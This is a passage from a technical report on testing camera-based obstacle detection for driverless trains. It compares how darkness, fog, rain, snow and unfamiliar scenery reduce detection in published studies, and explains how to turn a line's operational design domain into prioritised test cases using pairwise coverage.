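| Truck | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Traffic light | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Sky | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

Taken at face value, the results mean that the network still finds the track at night but hardly recognises a train standing on it. It would have passed a test that scored only track detection, even though its average score over all 19 classes fell to 0.37.

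IoU falls both when a network misses pixels and when it wrongly adds them, so the score alone doesn't show which error occurred. Suppose a vehicle ahead covers 1,000 pixels. A network that finds 180 of them and adds no others has an IoU of 0.18. A network that finds 900 of them but also labels 4,000 background pixels as vehicle has the same IoU, 900/5,000. A train using the first network may hit the vehicle, while one using the second would brake. The sky's IoU of 0.14 suggests that the network labelled much of the black sky as other classes, so false alarms may account for some of the fall in those classes' scores. Testers should ask for missed pixels and wrongly added pixels to be reported separately.

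### Using the daylight edits as a control

The cloudy and sunny edits cut the score for humans from 0.62 to 0.50 and 0.48, although both show ordinary daylight and should do little harm. Decker and colleagues noticed that the drawing network handles sky, vegetation and rails well but leaves clear artefacts in scenes with buildings, people and cars. Part of every loss in those classes therefore probably comes from the drawing rather than the weather.

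A simple correction is to compare the night images with the cloudy and sunny ones rather than with the originals, because the same network redrew all three sets.

| Class | Total loss at night | Loss already present in the daylight edits | Loss left over for night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on rails | 0.56 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.41–0.46 |
| Human | 0.30 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Car | 0.28 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.19–0.21 |
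| Truck | 0.30 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Rail track | 0.05 | None | 0.05–0.06 |

Night is still the most harmful edit after this correction. Scores at night are more than 70% lower than in the daylight edits for vehicles on rails, and about a third lower for humans. For trucks, most of the loss already appears in the daylight edits, so their near-zero night score is weak evidence of the effect of darkness.

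The correction assumes that the network draws equally well by day and by night, which may be wrong. If it was trained on few night scenes, it may draw people less well at night than in sunshine, and the loss left after the correction would still include the effect of drawing errors. The correction could also subtract too much. Turning a grey scene sunny changes the light on everything in it, so some of the loss in the daylight edits could come from the light rather than from drawing errors.

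A better control would redraw each image with its own unchanged style vectors. The difference in detection score between the original and that copy would measure how much redrawing alone hurts detection. Decker and colleagues do not report this score. Even this control would not show how closely the drawn night resembles a real one, because the method does not calculate the reach of a headlamp, the sensor noise or the blur of a longer exposure.

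For snow, the same subtraction leaves a loss of 0.01 to 0.03 for humans but 0.17 for the trackbed. This difference makes sense because lying snow covers the ground first. The control is weaker for snow, though, because the snow edit also replaced the style vectors of people and vehicles, while the daylight edits replaced only the sky's.

### Sudden failures during a gradual change

The Siemens team also moved images from one condition to another in small steps. They blended the two style vectors,

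z(λ) = (1 − λ) · z_original + λ · z_night

and raised λ from 0 to 1, which gives a series of pictures from daylight through dusk to night.

In one series of increasingly dark images, a rail vehicle stands ahead of the train. The network outlines the vehicle well in the original light, but there is a point in the series where it detects most of the vehicle at one step and misses most of it at the next. The vehicle also looks less natural as the image darkens, so a person has to judge whether the network failed or the altered image was too unrealistic.

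The errors in another series are harder to attribute to the redrawing. The original image is already sunny and the redrawn sunny version looks much the same, but the network now labels the rail tracks as tram tracks. As the image changes from sunny to night, the label suddenly becomes correct again, although the rails have hardly changed. In a third series, the network switches its label from rail track to tram track as snow appears, again with little visible change in the tracks.

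These are single images, so they give no failure rate, but they show that good results at noon and midnight do not guarantee a good result at dusk. A tester stepping through such a series should look for a jump in the score between two nearly identical pictures. Confusing rail with tram track may do little harm, but the same instability between a person and a signal post would be harmful.

### What later railway tests found on real images

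The Siemens study is an early one that used an older network and artificial night images. In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) tested four detectors on real recordings. They placed obstacles such as people, rocks, branches and parcels on an 80 m test site in Chengdu, where machines could produce rain and smog. For training, they pasted obstacles onto 10,000 frames from online videos of railways in sunny, rainy and snowy weather. The table gives each detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

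| Condition | YOLOv5-s | NanoDet | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.7 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Rain | 52.4 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| Fog | 38.9 | 36.1 | 40.9 | 46.8 |
| Dark | 31.8 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 34.1 |

Relative to normal conditions, the four detectors lost 11–16% in rain, 27–39% in fog and 46–51% in the dark. The order was the same for all four, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But all four learned from the same images, and Guo and Rambach suspect that these included too few dark and foggy scenes. If so, part of the ranking reflects the training data, and better data could change it.

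The fog result is hard to apply elsewhere unless the visibility was measured. Under Koschmieder's law, contrast depends on the ratio of distance to visibility. Contrast falls to 22% at 50 m in dense fog with a visibility of 100 m, and at 600 m in mist with a visibility of 1,200 m. Ordinary mist can therefore reduce contrast as much at a train's stopping distance as dense fog does on a short test site, and a person at that distance also covers far fewer pixels.

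Distance alone hurt detection about as much as fog. One detector's mAP fell from 72.4 for obstacles within 15 m to 43.7 for those at 60–75 m. The detectors worked on images reduced to 640 pixels, in which an obstacle at 70 m was less than 20 pixels in size. A person at 600 m would appear roughly that size through the long lens assumed earlier, so the 60–75 m band, where detection was worst, most resembles the railway task.

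Guo and Rambach also report accuracies above 90% for whole events, which they classify by majority vote over the frames of a 15-second video. This delay is acceptable for a fixed camera beside the track, but a train at 100 km/h travels 417 m in that time, about two-thirds of its stopping distance.

Two other publications don't separate their results by condition. *An Intelligent Obstacle Detection Method for Rail Transit Scenarios* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 87.1 for people, boxes and billboards on images that mix day and night. The score at night could be much lower, since 92 by day and about 67 at night would give roughly the same total if a fifth of the objects appeared at night. *From Point Clouds to Predictive Maintenance*, a review of railway monitoring, quotes a loss of 31.1% to 60.4% in camera detection from rain, snow and fog. This is in line with the fog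 results from Chengdu, but the range covers all three kinds of weather together, so it doesn't show which one hurts detection most.

Separate scores for each condition can also mislead if the scenes differ. In the road study *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras*, a detector reached an AP of 0.799 in rain and 0.840–0.875 in the other conditions, scoring highest at night. The night recordings showed a few well-lit junctions with little traffic, while the densest scenes were rainy or cloudy. A railway test could similarly overstate night performance if its night images came mainly from lit stations.

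The evidence on vibration is much thinner. *AI-based Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Train Control using Image Recognition* (Tiedemann, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Kiel University, describes field tests on a 17 km line between Malente and Lütjenburg. The software marks the rails, detects objects and combines both results into a danger score that a controller could use to decide whether to brake. In a sharp image, it found the rails and the obstacles, and the obstacle score was 80. In an image with vibration blur and low contrast, it missed objects, and the overall score was about 20, which made the line look safer. Two images cannot show how often this happens, but they illustrate that an output of "no obstacle" can mean either that the line is clear or that the software missed something.

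### A change of scenery in RAIL-BENCH

Bätz and colleagues tested a change of scenery but did not break down the results by weather or light. Further training on railway images raised the mAP of the detector YOLOv11L from 20.4 to 35.1 on easy objects, from 13.5 to 25.5 on moderate ones and from 9.8 to 16.7 on hard ones. Attributing the whole gain to distribution shift would overstate the shift's effect.

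The original detector had no class for signal poles or catenary poles, so it would have scored 0 on both even in familiar scenes. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the average score over all seven classes rose by 14.5 points, and those two classes accounted for 8.5 of those points. Over the five shared classes, the average rose from 24.8 to 33.1. Even this comparison includes railway signals, for which the original detector had to use its class for road traffic lights.

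People are the better comparison, because both models had a class for them. The AP gain described earlier means the detector without railway training scored 23% lower on people than the detector with it, though part of that gap may exist because the trained detector learned how the annotators draw boxes. With railway training, AP rose about 8 points for trains and about 5 for road vehicles. It fell for bicycles, from a score that was already very low. That drop is weak evidence about shift, but it shows that extra railway training can make results worse for a class, which a tester who looks only at mAP would miss.

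A newer kind of detector, which takes a written description of each object instead of a fixed list of classes, did no better without railway training. It scored 18.7 on easy objects and 43.5 on people.

After a shift between two railway datasets, a track-detection network still located the rails roughly but placed them imprecisely. Bätz and colleagues trained the network, called YOLinO, on RailSem19 and then on their own images. They cut each rail into short segments and counted a segment as found if the prediction was close enough and had nearly the same direction. With a tolerance of 1% of the image width, the extra training raised the AP only from 66.9 to 68.7. With a tolerance of 0.1%, about two pixels on a frame 1,920 pixels wide, it raised the AP from 7.4 to 26.0. An error of two pixels hardly matters close to the train, but at 600 m with the long lens it corresponds to 24 cm on the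 ground, enough to affect whether a person counts as inside the danger zone.

### A road study that changes one factor at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) split the environment of road vehicles into scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user. They trained networks to steer a car in one setting and tested them in others that differed in one, two or three of these factors. The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from real recordings. A run succeeds if no event ends it before 200 simulator steps, just under seven seconds.

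On average, moving from the country to the city reduced the success rate by 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and moderate rain by 7%. The seasonal figures are odd, with reductions of 10% from summer to autumn, 15% from summer to spring, and 85% from autumn to spring.

The averages probably differ because they come from different models, not because spring looks that much stranger after autumn than after summer. The only model that the study describes as trained on autumn scenes learned from a single recording, while the others learned from five or fourteen. The 85% probably measures how badly that model generalised, so it should not count as evidence about seasons.

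The 7% loss for rain also seems to come from one model. In the detailed results, rain occurs only in city scenes, so a model must have already trained in the city for rain to be the only change. The model that meets this condition trained in three environments and succeeded in 93.1% of rainy runs, which matches the reported loss. Similarly, Mallak and Maalouf recommend winter training because a model trained on snowy scenes kept a success rate of 98% after one change, but the only listed environment that differs from its training in one factor replaces cars with animals, one of the mildest changes in the study.

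More evidence supports the losses for city and night, but they depend heavily on the model. A network that used image features from BLIP-2, a large model with broad prior training, lost only 8 percentage points at night but 39 in the city. Without such features, a network of the same type fell from 100% to 63% after one change of any kind. The 2023 railway result may therefore not apply to newer networks, which might cope better with darkness. However, processing time limits the choice of network. The BLIP-2 version needs about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a train at 100 km/h travels 65 m. A version with features from another pretrained model, DINO, needs about 40 milliseconds and succeeded in 84% of runs in unfamiliar settings, compared with 57% without pretrained features.

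The losses also do not simply add up, so a tester cannot safely estimate the effect of a combination by adding two separate results. City and night together reduced detection performance by 29%, slightly less than either alone, perhaps because street lamps help. A change from spring to summer combined with night reduced it by 81%. Different models may again explain part of the difference between these two combinations.

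Several of these numbers do not apply to trains. The score measures steering, which the rails control on a train, and much of the loss in the city may come from navigating junctions and traffic. A network could miss a person 600 m ahead and still complete a seven-second run. The study did not test fog, and its urban nights have street lighting that a rural line lacks. *Deep Learning-Driven Pose Extraction and Spatiotemporal Refinement for Human Detection*, which deals with people on railway tracks, states that railway infrastructure has a fixed geometry. That should make an unfamiliar line easier to handle than an unfamiliar city. Railway testers can still use the study's method of changing one factor while holding the others constant.

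### How easily someone notices the failure

A drop in accuracy is more dangerous if the system stays confident. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) compares the confidence of three networks with their accuracy on small cut-outs from road images, each showing one object. If a network gives 100 objects a confidence of 90% and classifies 70 correctly, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points. The *calibration error* is the average of this gap over all confidence levels.

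On familiar data, the networks classified about 94% of the objects correctly. Heavy rain simulated with an image filter reduced accuracy to below 75% and produced one of the largest calibration errors. Real snow scenes from Canada reduced accuracy by less than 10 points, and images from a different camera setup made little difference. Unusual members of a known class, such as concrete mixers or seated people, also had a very high calibration error, although accuracy fell only moderately. Low confidence is therefore a poor warning of mistakes in heavy rain and on unusual objects.

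These results also qualify the mild losses in rain from the other studies. Moderate rain on a test site is a different condition from a heavy filter over a photograph, and a system that copes with drizzle may not cope with a downpour. Because every cut-out contains an object, these tests also can't show how often a network would miss an object entirely. If a detector misses a person in the dark, it outputs no box, so there is no confidence score to check.

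An operator can use a clock to know when it is night and a visibility sensor to detect most fog, but cannot tell from either that the detector has just missed a person. Knowing the condition reduces the risk only if there is a practical response, such as running trains more slowly. An operator can do that on a few foggy mornings, but hardly on every evening of the year.

### A ranking for the tester

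A rough priority for each change is the product of three factors: the loss in detection, the share of operating hours it affects, and the share of failures that nobody notices in time. Suppose, for illustration, that night makes up 35% of operating hours, rain 8% and fog 2%. The measured detection losses for YOLOv5-s in Chengdu were 46% at night, 11% in rain and 34% in fog. Multiplying each loss by its share of hours gives 16 for night, 0.9 for rain and 0.7 for fog. Even if fog prevented all detection, its score would be only 2. Night would still match that if the operator caught seven out of eight night failures and no fog failures.

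The products can only suggest an order, because AP is not a miss rate. The ranking below also accounts for the greater distances on a railway and how much the operator can do about each change.

| Rank | Change | Measured loss | Exposure | How easily someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Darkness on unlit track | 46–51% of mAP in Guo and Rambach; the most harmful edit in Decker and colleagues | Every day | The condition is obvious, a missed person is not |
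| 2 | Fog and mist | 27–39% of mAP within 80 m, probably more at 600 m | Rare in most places, but affects many trains at once | Sensors can measure it, except in local patches |
| 3 | Unfamiliar line or scenery | 23% lower AP for people without railway training in Bätz and colleagues | All day on a new line | Hard, because the images look normal |
| 4 | Vibration blur | One failed example in Tiedemann | Depends on track and mounting | Hard if the output is simply "no obstacle" |
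| 5 | Snow | Trackbed IoU of 0.55, against 0.72 in the daylight edits | Weeks or months in cold regions | Easy |
| 6 | Rain | 11–16% of mAP, much more under a heavy rain filter | Common | Easy for rain, harder for droplets on the pane |
| 7 | Change between sun and cloud | Little beyond the drawing errors | Constant | Rarely matters |

Darkness is fairly secure in first place, because two railway studies with different methods agree on it and it occurs every day. Fog and unfamiliar scenery could change places. Fog ranks higher here because its effect grows with distance, whereas an operator can collect images of a new line before the first driverless run. A second sensor may also help in fog. Yan and Bengtsson rate the weather resistance of cameras as low, LiDAR as medium and radar as very high, although these are judgements rather than measurements. Vibration's fourth place is little more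 than a guess, but it is easy to test and could be ruled out early.

The ranking sets the order of testing and does not excuse a poor result further down for any condition inside the ODD.

None of these studies measured the effect of low sun, tunnel exits, heat shimmer or a tilted camera, so these conditions are unranked. The sunny images from Siemens show a bright sky, but not the sun shining into the lens. On a mountain line with many tunnels, overexposed exits could rank directly below darkness, but only a measurement on that line can show whether they do.

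## Turning a railway's operating conditions into a list of test cases

Darkness ranks first among the measured losses. A test case for it must specify how dark the night is, whether the rails are wet and what kind of place the train is approaching. To write such test cases, the tester describes the route and its service, lists the environmental factors, sets measurable limits for each, records how often each value occurs and marks the combinations that cannot occur. The tester then draws the tests from the remaining combinations.

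### Describing the route and the service

An imaginary branch line has a top speed of 100 km/h, five stations, a tunnel and 12 level crossings. Forty trains a day run between 5 a.m. and midnight. The timetable belongs in the description of the line's operating conditions because it determines which conditions the trains meet. Fog at 3 a.m. is harmless if it clears before the first departure, but the 5 a.m. train runs in the dark for much of the year.

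ISO 34503 (2023), an international standard for specifying the operational design domain (ODD) of automated road vehicles, sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, meaning anything that moves. *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adds a fourth group for railways, which covers operational tasks such as letting passengers on and off. These tasks belong in the list of conditions because a train that stops at a platform must also check for people near its closing doors.

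They also explain that ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which is everything the vehicle may actually encounter. The description of the branch line is a target operational domain. Any condition that is in this description but not in the ODD, such as heavy snowfall, still needs a test of how the train reacts.

An ODD can also omit features of the railway. Under Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon's rule, an ODD that includes a zone also includes everything in it that is not explicitly excluded. An ODD that lists "branch line" therefore also covers the line's level crossings and its tunnel. This is the safer default, because developers must then test any feature they forgot to mention.

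### What the existing rail lists contain

Testers can start from several published lists of factors. In 2021, Tonk and colleagues proposed an ODD for remotely driven trains that extends PAS 1883, a British specification for road vehicles. ISO 34503 also builds on PAS 1883, and its environmental part covers weather, particles in the air, illumination and the vehicle's data connections.

Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon reviewed the road standard to decide which attributes could apply to railways unchanged, which needed adapting and which should be dropped. Their list of track-surface conditions contains ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wetness and contamination. They added ice hanging from the overhead line or its masts. They also included conditions that are easy to overlook, such as rails painted white because of heat, or extra rails for a second gauge, which can cause errors in software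 that finds the track by its rails. They wrote the list for Germany and expect other countries to extend it.

The German research project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, wrote an operational design domain (ODD) for a driverless regional train with learned obstacle detection. In *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, Weiss, Zeller and colleagues (2024) describe how to define such an ODD and maintain it during development. Their list of operating conditions, which Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon summarise, also follows ISO 34503. It includes flames as a light source, and wheelchairs and animals among the things that move. It also includes drag shoes, the metal wedges that staff place on a rail to stop wagons.

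In *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report on the project, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues distinguish an ODD *taxonomy* from an ODD *description*. The taxonomy is a general catalogue of attributes for driverless trains, and it gives each attribute a measurable scale or a set of named values. The description applies the catalogue to one service and can state the range of values in which operation is safe. For example, "rain in millimetres per hour" would belong in the taxonomy and "up to 10 mm/h" in the description. Railways can share a taxonomy, but a description copied from another line may permit operation in conditions that nobody has tested on the new line.

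The safe.trAIn taxonomy became the starting point for DIN DKE SPEC 99004, *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail*, which the German standards body DIN published in 2025. This free document has less formal standing than a full DIN standard. Its taxonomy has the same three top-level groups as ISO 34503. The document covers the ODD throughout a system's life, from the operational concept through risk analysis and validation to monitoring in service, with separate parts on reducing the ODD, balancing the data and planning the tests. Its worked examples are obstacle detection, visual inspection of trains for maintenance, and remote driving.

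Roßbach and colleagues (2024) use an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a domain and how they relate, to link the ODD to test generation, evaluation and monitoring. This link keeps the meaning of "heavy rain" the same throughout. Without it, the tests might stop at 5 mm/h while the monitor on the train raises an alarm only at 20 mm/h, so the train could run for hours in untested rain without an alarm.

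### Setting limits that someone can measure

The next table gives five factors for the branch line. The limits are illustrative and do not come from a standard.

| Factor | Values | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, low sun, twilight, lit night, unlit night | Low sun: direct sun less than 10° high and within 30° of the direction of travel. Twilight: sun up to 6° below the horizon. After that, lit night means at least 1 lux on the track, unlit night less |
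| Precipitation | None, light rain, heavier rain, snowfall | Light rain below 2.5 mm/h, heavier rain up to 10 mm/h, snowfall up to 1 mm/h of melted water |
| Visibility | Good, reduced, poor | Above 4,000 m, 2,000–4,000 m, 1,000–2,000 m |
| Ground | Dry, wet, snow-covered | Snow-covered: at least half the sleeper area hidden, snow no deeper than 10 cm |
| Scene | Open line, station, level crossing, tunnel mouth, town | Position on the map |

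Lux readings alone are not enough to distinguish the five light states. Twilight and a lit platform can both measure 5 lux, but twilight gives soft light from the whole sky, while the platform has bright pools under its lamps. Low sun is defined by the sun's angle rather than the light level.

Railways already have classes for rain, snow and solar radiation, for instance in *Railway applications*, a draft European standard for equipment. Those classes describe what a device has to withstand, but a camera housing can survive heavy rain while the camera inside records nothing useful. Perception therefore needs limits that relate to the image.

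For visibility, such limits follow from the stopping distance. An object 600 m away keeps 64% of its contrast at the mild end of the "reduced" band but only 41% at the worse end. A test at 3,900 m visibility would count towards that band but leave out most of its harder conditions. The tester should therefore test each band near its worse end.

The edge of the ODD needs tests on both sides. At a visibility of 1,050 m the train has to detect the obstacle, and at 950 m it has to recognise that it has left the ODD. *safe.trAIn*, Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg's own final report on the project, calls dynamic and ambiguous boundary areas especially critical for safety. Drifting fog is one example, since a train may cross the limit several times in a minute.

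Some limits should depend on speed. Because a slow train stops in a much shorter distance, an ODD could permit fog with 400 m of visibility at 40 km/h and forbid it at 100 km/h. The tester then needs an extra case in which the train reaches the fog at full speed and has to slow down in time.

A label such as "bad weather" is too vague for a test case, because one crew could tick it off after drizzle at 1 mm/h and another after a downpour at 30 mm/h. Vague labels also hide gaps in the training data. Weiß and colleagues describe Fraunhofer's software for safe.trAIn, which translates image labels into ODD attributes and shows where the two overlap and where data are missing. An image labelled only "bad weather" does not clearly match any one attribute, and if someone counts it as rain, fog and snow, it appears to fill three gaps.

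### Recording frequencies and excluding combinations

To estimate how often each combination of conditions occurs, a tester can match the timetable to a weather archive. For each past train run, the tester looks up the sun's position in astronomical tables and takes the rain and visibility from the nearest weather station, then counts the runs in each combination. Multiplying separate averages for darkness, rain and fog would ignore correlations between them. Fog is often local, so staff reports or a sensor on the line should supplement the archive.

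Exposure is sometimes better counted in events, such as crossing passes, than in hours. Forty trains a day over 12 crossings make 480 passes a day, or about 175,000 a year. A combination of conditions that accounts for 0.1% of those passes still occurs about 175 times a year on this one small line.

Next, the tester marks the combinations that cannot occur. Rain wets bare ground within a few minutes, so the list can exclude rain on dry ground if a separate test covers those first minutes. This removes 2 × 1 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 150 combinations: two precipitation states, one ground state, five light states, three visibility bands and five scenes.

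A power cut can leave a station unlit at night while trains are running, so this combination can't be excluded just because the lamps are normally on. "Impossible" should mean that physics forbids the combination or that a safeguard reliably keeps the train out of it, such as a message that stops the train before it reaches a dark station. A wrong exclusion is hard to discover later because nobody will run the test that could expose it.

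### Counting the combinations

Before any exclusions, the table gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 900 combinations of conditions. Each would need many runs with different obstacles at different distances. Testing all 900 on a real railway is impractical because the crew would have to wait for most of the weather conditions to occur.

Software testers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, which requires each value of one factor to appear with each value of every other factor in at least one test. A test on an unlit night in light rain at a level crossing covers three pairs, and its values for visibility and ground add seven more. The five factors in the table produce 158 pairs in all.

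At least 25 tests are necessary, because there are five light states and five scenes and one test can cover only one pair of them. For this example 25 are also enough. Number the values of each factor from 0 in the order of the table. Then run one test for each light state a and each scene b, and choose the rest by the remainder after division by 5:

- precipitation from a + b
- visibility from a + 2b
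- ground from a + 3b

If a factor has only three or four values, any of them can be used for a remainder that has no matching value. Any two of the five numbers determine a and b, so for any two factors every pair of remainders occurs exactly once, and the 25 tests cover all 158 pairs of values.

Covering every triple takes at least 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 tests, because light, scene and precipitation alone form 100 triples. A similar construction with three starting numbers covers them all in 125 tests, so the minimum is between 100 and 125.

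### What pairwise coverage misses

The pairwise list includes five tests on an unlit night. With the free places filled in one permissible way, they are:

| Scene | Precipitation | Visibility | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open line | None | Good | Dry |
| Station | None | Reduced | Snow-covered |
| Level crossing | Light rain | Good | Dry |
| Tunnel mouth | Heavier rain | Good | Snow-covered |
| Town | Snowfall | Poor | Wet |

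The list includes tests that combine an unlit night with each kind of precipitation and each kind of ground. Another test combines rain with wet ground, but in daylight. The list therefore covers every pair among unlit night, rain and wet ground, but no test combines all three.

Falling rain, wet rails and darkness together could cause an error that no two of them cause. Wet rails at night reflect a distant lamp as a long bright line, but if the rain has stopped, the camera's pane may be clear and the line sharp. If rain is falling at night but the ground is still dry, there are droplets on the pane but the track stays dull. By day, lamps are too weak to matter. With all three conditions, droplets can smear the reflections across an already dark image, and the software may mistake a smear for a rail. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but in Mallak and Maalouf's road tests the losses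 from two changes did not simply add up, which is a reason not to infer the combined effect from separate tests.

The exclusion rule does not reliably close this gap. Because it forbids rain on dry ground, the test at the level crossing has to use wet or snow-covered ground. If the tester chooses wet ground, the list gains the triple at a level crossing, though perhaps not on the open line or at a station. With snow-covered ground, the triple is still missing. In both cases, 25 tests still cover all the permitted pairs after a few changes in the free places.

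The example has 616 three-way combinations and each test covers 10, so 25 tests cover at most 250 and leave at least 366 untested. A pairwise list is a reasonable minimum, but a list with "100% pairwise coverage" can still miss more than half of the three-way combinations.

A better compromise is to test every possible combination of the factors that are physically linked and to cover the other factors in pairs. Light, precipitation and ground are linked because they all affect how the track reflects light. They form 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, or 50 without rain on dry ground. The tester can cover every remaining pair by varying the scene and visibility band across those 50 tests. This takes twice as many tests as pairwise coverage alone. The number of runs needed for each condition is a separate, statistical question.

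### Deciding what to test first

Collecting outdoor data for even 50 conditions can take more than a year, so the order matters. A tester could rank the conditions by how often they occur on the route, how much harm a missed obstacle would cause, or how badly the model has done in each so far. The invented figures below show how much these rankings can differ.

| Combination | Share of operating hours | Harm if the system misses an obstacle | Miss rate so far |
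|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, open line | 35% | Severe, but people are rarely on the track | 1% |
| Lit night, station | 10% | Severe, with people close to the track | 5% |
| Unlit night, rain, level crossing | 0.4% | Very severe, with road vehicles on the track | Not tested |
| Twilight, lying snow, town | 0.1% | Severe, at low speed | 30% |

Ranking conditions by frequency puts clear days first. This suits an estimate of average performance, but if 100 test runs are divided according to each condition's share of operating hours, 35 go to clear days, the easiest condition, and the rainy level crossing probably gets none. Past frequencies also go out of date, for example when an extra late-evening train changes the share of operating hours in darkness.

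Ranking test cases by hazard rightly puts the level crossing first. But it hardly helps to order the lighting conditions, because hitting a person is equally severe at noon and at dusk. Accident records are also an incomplete guide because they mostly describe trains with human drivers. A driver who knows the line is unlikely to mistake a reflection for a rail, so the records may not include that error even if a camera system makes it often.

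Ranking test cases by **known weakness** puts twilight and snow first. This finds faults quickly, often where nobody would have guessed. Because complete coverage is unrealistic, researchers at Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg worked on systematically dividing the range of possible inputs to find critical regions and test rare cases there. But a weakness is known only where someone has already tested. The rainy level crossing has no measured miss rate, so a spreadsheet that treats the empty cell as zero will rank it last. Retraining can also change where the model is weak, so a ranking made for one version may be wrong for the next.

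None of the three ranks the lit station first, though it would produce the most misses even if people were equally common everywhere, since 10% × 5% is more than 35% × 1%. People are far more common at stations, which is another reason to rank it first.

A workable rule is to run all 50 conditions on the list first, as a minimum, regardless of how they rank. The tester then adds tests for the most hazardous scenes. Each scene appears in 10 of the listed conditions, so running all 50 at level crossings adds 40 tests. In the next round, the tester starts from each condition where the model did poorly and changes one factor by one step, for instance from twilight to lit night, to find how far the problem extends. Finally, some runs should use ordinary trains on randomly chosen dates, with no condition selected in advance. These runs reflect how often conditions occur in practice, and they can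 also include conditions that nobody thought to list.

### Factors that nobody listed

The long reflections on wet rails appear only when there is a lamp ahead, and the table of factors has no entry for one. The table records the light on the track near the train, so an "unlit night" may or may not include a bright lamp 400 m away. A crew could run all 900 combinations without seeing the reflections.

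Weiss and colleagues regard an inadequately defined ODD as a major safety concern for the whole development. They aim to provide evidence of "sufficient completeness and consistency", which is a weaker claim than completeness and the only realistic one. In safe.trAIn, much of this evidence came from how the team built the list. Fraunhofer collected earlier ODDs and descriptions of the railway, held workshops with groups of experts, and repeatedly revised the list with the groups' representatives. International experts from outside the project then reworked the taxonomy for the DIN specification.

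Expert review is good at finding factors that at least one participant has encountered. It is weaker on conditions that cause problems for a camera but not for a person, because railway staff have had no reason to notice them. Comparing the ODD with the data doesn't solve this, because software can detect that the ODD lists snow and the images contain none, but it can't detect a factor missing from both.

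Comparing two lists by different groups shows roughly how many factors both have missed. Suppose one group lists 40 factors, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both. The second group found 24 of the first group's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all factors, its 30 entries imply a total of 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together the lists contain 46, so about four are still missing. This estimate assumes that the groups worked independently. The rail lists described here are modelled on the road standards, so they are likely to omit some of the same factors, and the real number missing would be higher.

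Objects that the software does not recognize also point to omissions in the ODD. Weiß and colleagues report that during safe.trAIn, a program for detecting unfamiliar objects flagged a small signal between two tracks because the ODD's list of expected objects did not include it. The program had applied an incomplete list correctly. Someone should review these detections regularly and decide whether each object belongs in the ODD.

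The ODD therefore needs a version number and an owner for as long as the trains run. Louhichi and Sassi, in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, likewise propose a method that specifies the ODD through every phase of a railway system's life. Adding a forgotten factor does not always require more tests. With "lamp ahead" or "no lamp ahead" as a sixth factor, the number of combinations doubles to 1,800, but 25 tests can still cover every pair. Covering every permitted combination of light, precipitation, ground and lamp, however, takes 100 tests instead of 50. Recordings from before the change can count towards those 100 only if someone reviews them and notes where the lamps were.

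## Testing on real recordings from field trials and public datasets

Testers need recordings of each of the 50 conditions on the branch line's list. They can make them by running a train with cameras on a real line, or look for them in published data. Many recordings exist, but their owners rarely state the light, weather and season of each one, so testers can't tell which conditions it covers.

### What operators and suppliers have tried

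Sensors4Rail, a project of Deutsche Bahn, Siemens Mobility, Bosch Engineering and other partners, put sensors on a commuter train in Hamburg. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) lists three colour cameras, an infrared camera, six LiDARs and four radars. The train was tested on a 23 km section of the S21 line between Berliner Tor and Bergedorf. After a live demonstration in 2021, the partners extended the test runs and collected over 500 hours of data. The project's closing article, *Sensors4Rail* (Hauswald and colleagues, 2023), describes the weather and light as highly varied. That description does not show how many hours were recorded in each condition, so the data could include 30 hours of fog or none. DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, has since annotated 55 minutes of data from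 this train, about 0.2% of 500 hours.

Siemens is also testing obstacle detection on trains in daily service. Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways* lists rain, fog, snow and changing light as test conditions, but does not give the line, the number of hours or the detection rate. The company stores the raw sensor data along with the detections, so engineers can later run new software on recordings made in fog. It also promises consistent accuracy in bad weather for a related system on platforms, but that system uses fixed LiDAR sensors close to the track, so the promise does not apply to a camera on a moving train.

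Daily service is a better test of false alarms than of missed obstacles. People rarely stand on the track in front of a train, so a system could run for 1,000 hours without an alarm and still be unable to detect a person at 600 m. A trial during daily service therefore also needs staged obstacles.

The AutomatedTrain project demonstrated a complete driverless run in September 2026. According to Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation*, a Siemens Mireo train received a start command, tested itself and travelled from the depot to its starting station, detecting and reacting to obstacles on the way. The article does not report the lighting, weather, speed or detection distance. The run is evidence that perception, braking and train control can work together, but it is weak evidence about distant obstacles because trains normally move slowly around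 a depot and can stop within a short distance. Outside testers may be able to learn more from the recordings, since Digitale Schiene Deutschland offers companies and research institutes access to datasets for GoA4 in its *AutomatedTrain DataFactory Interview*.

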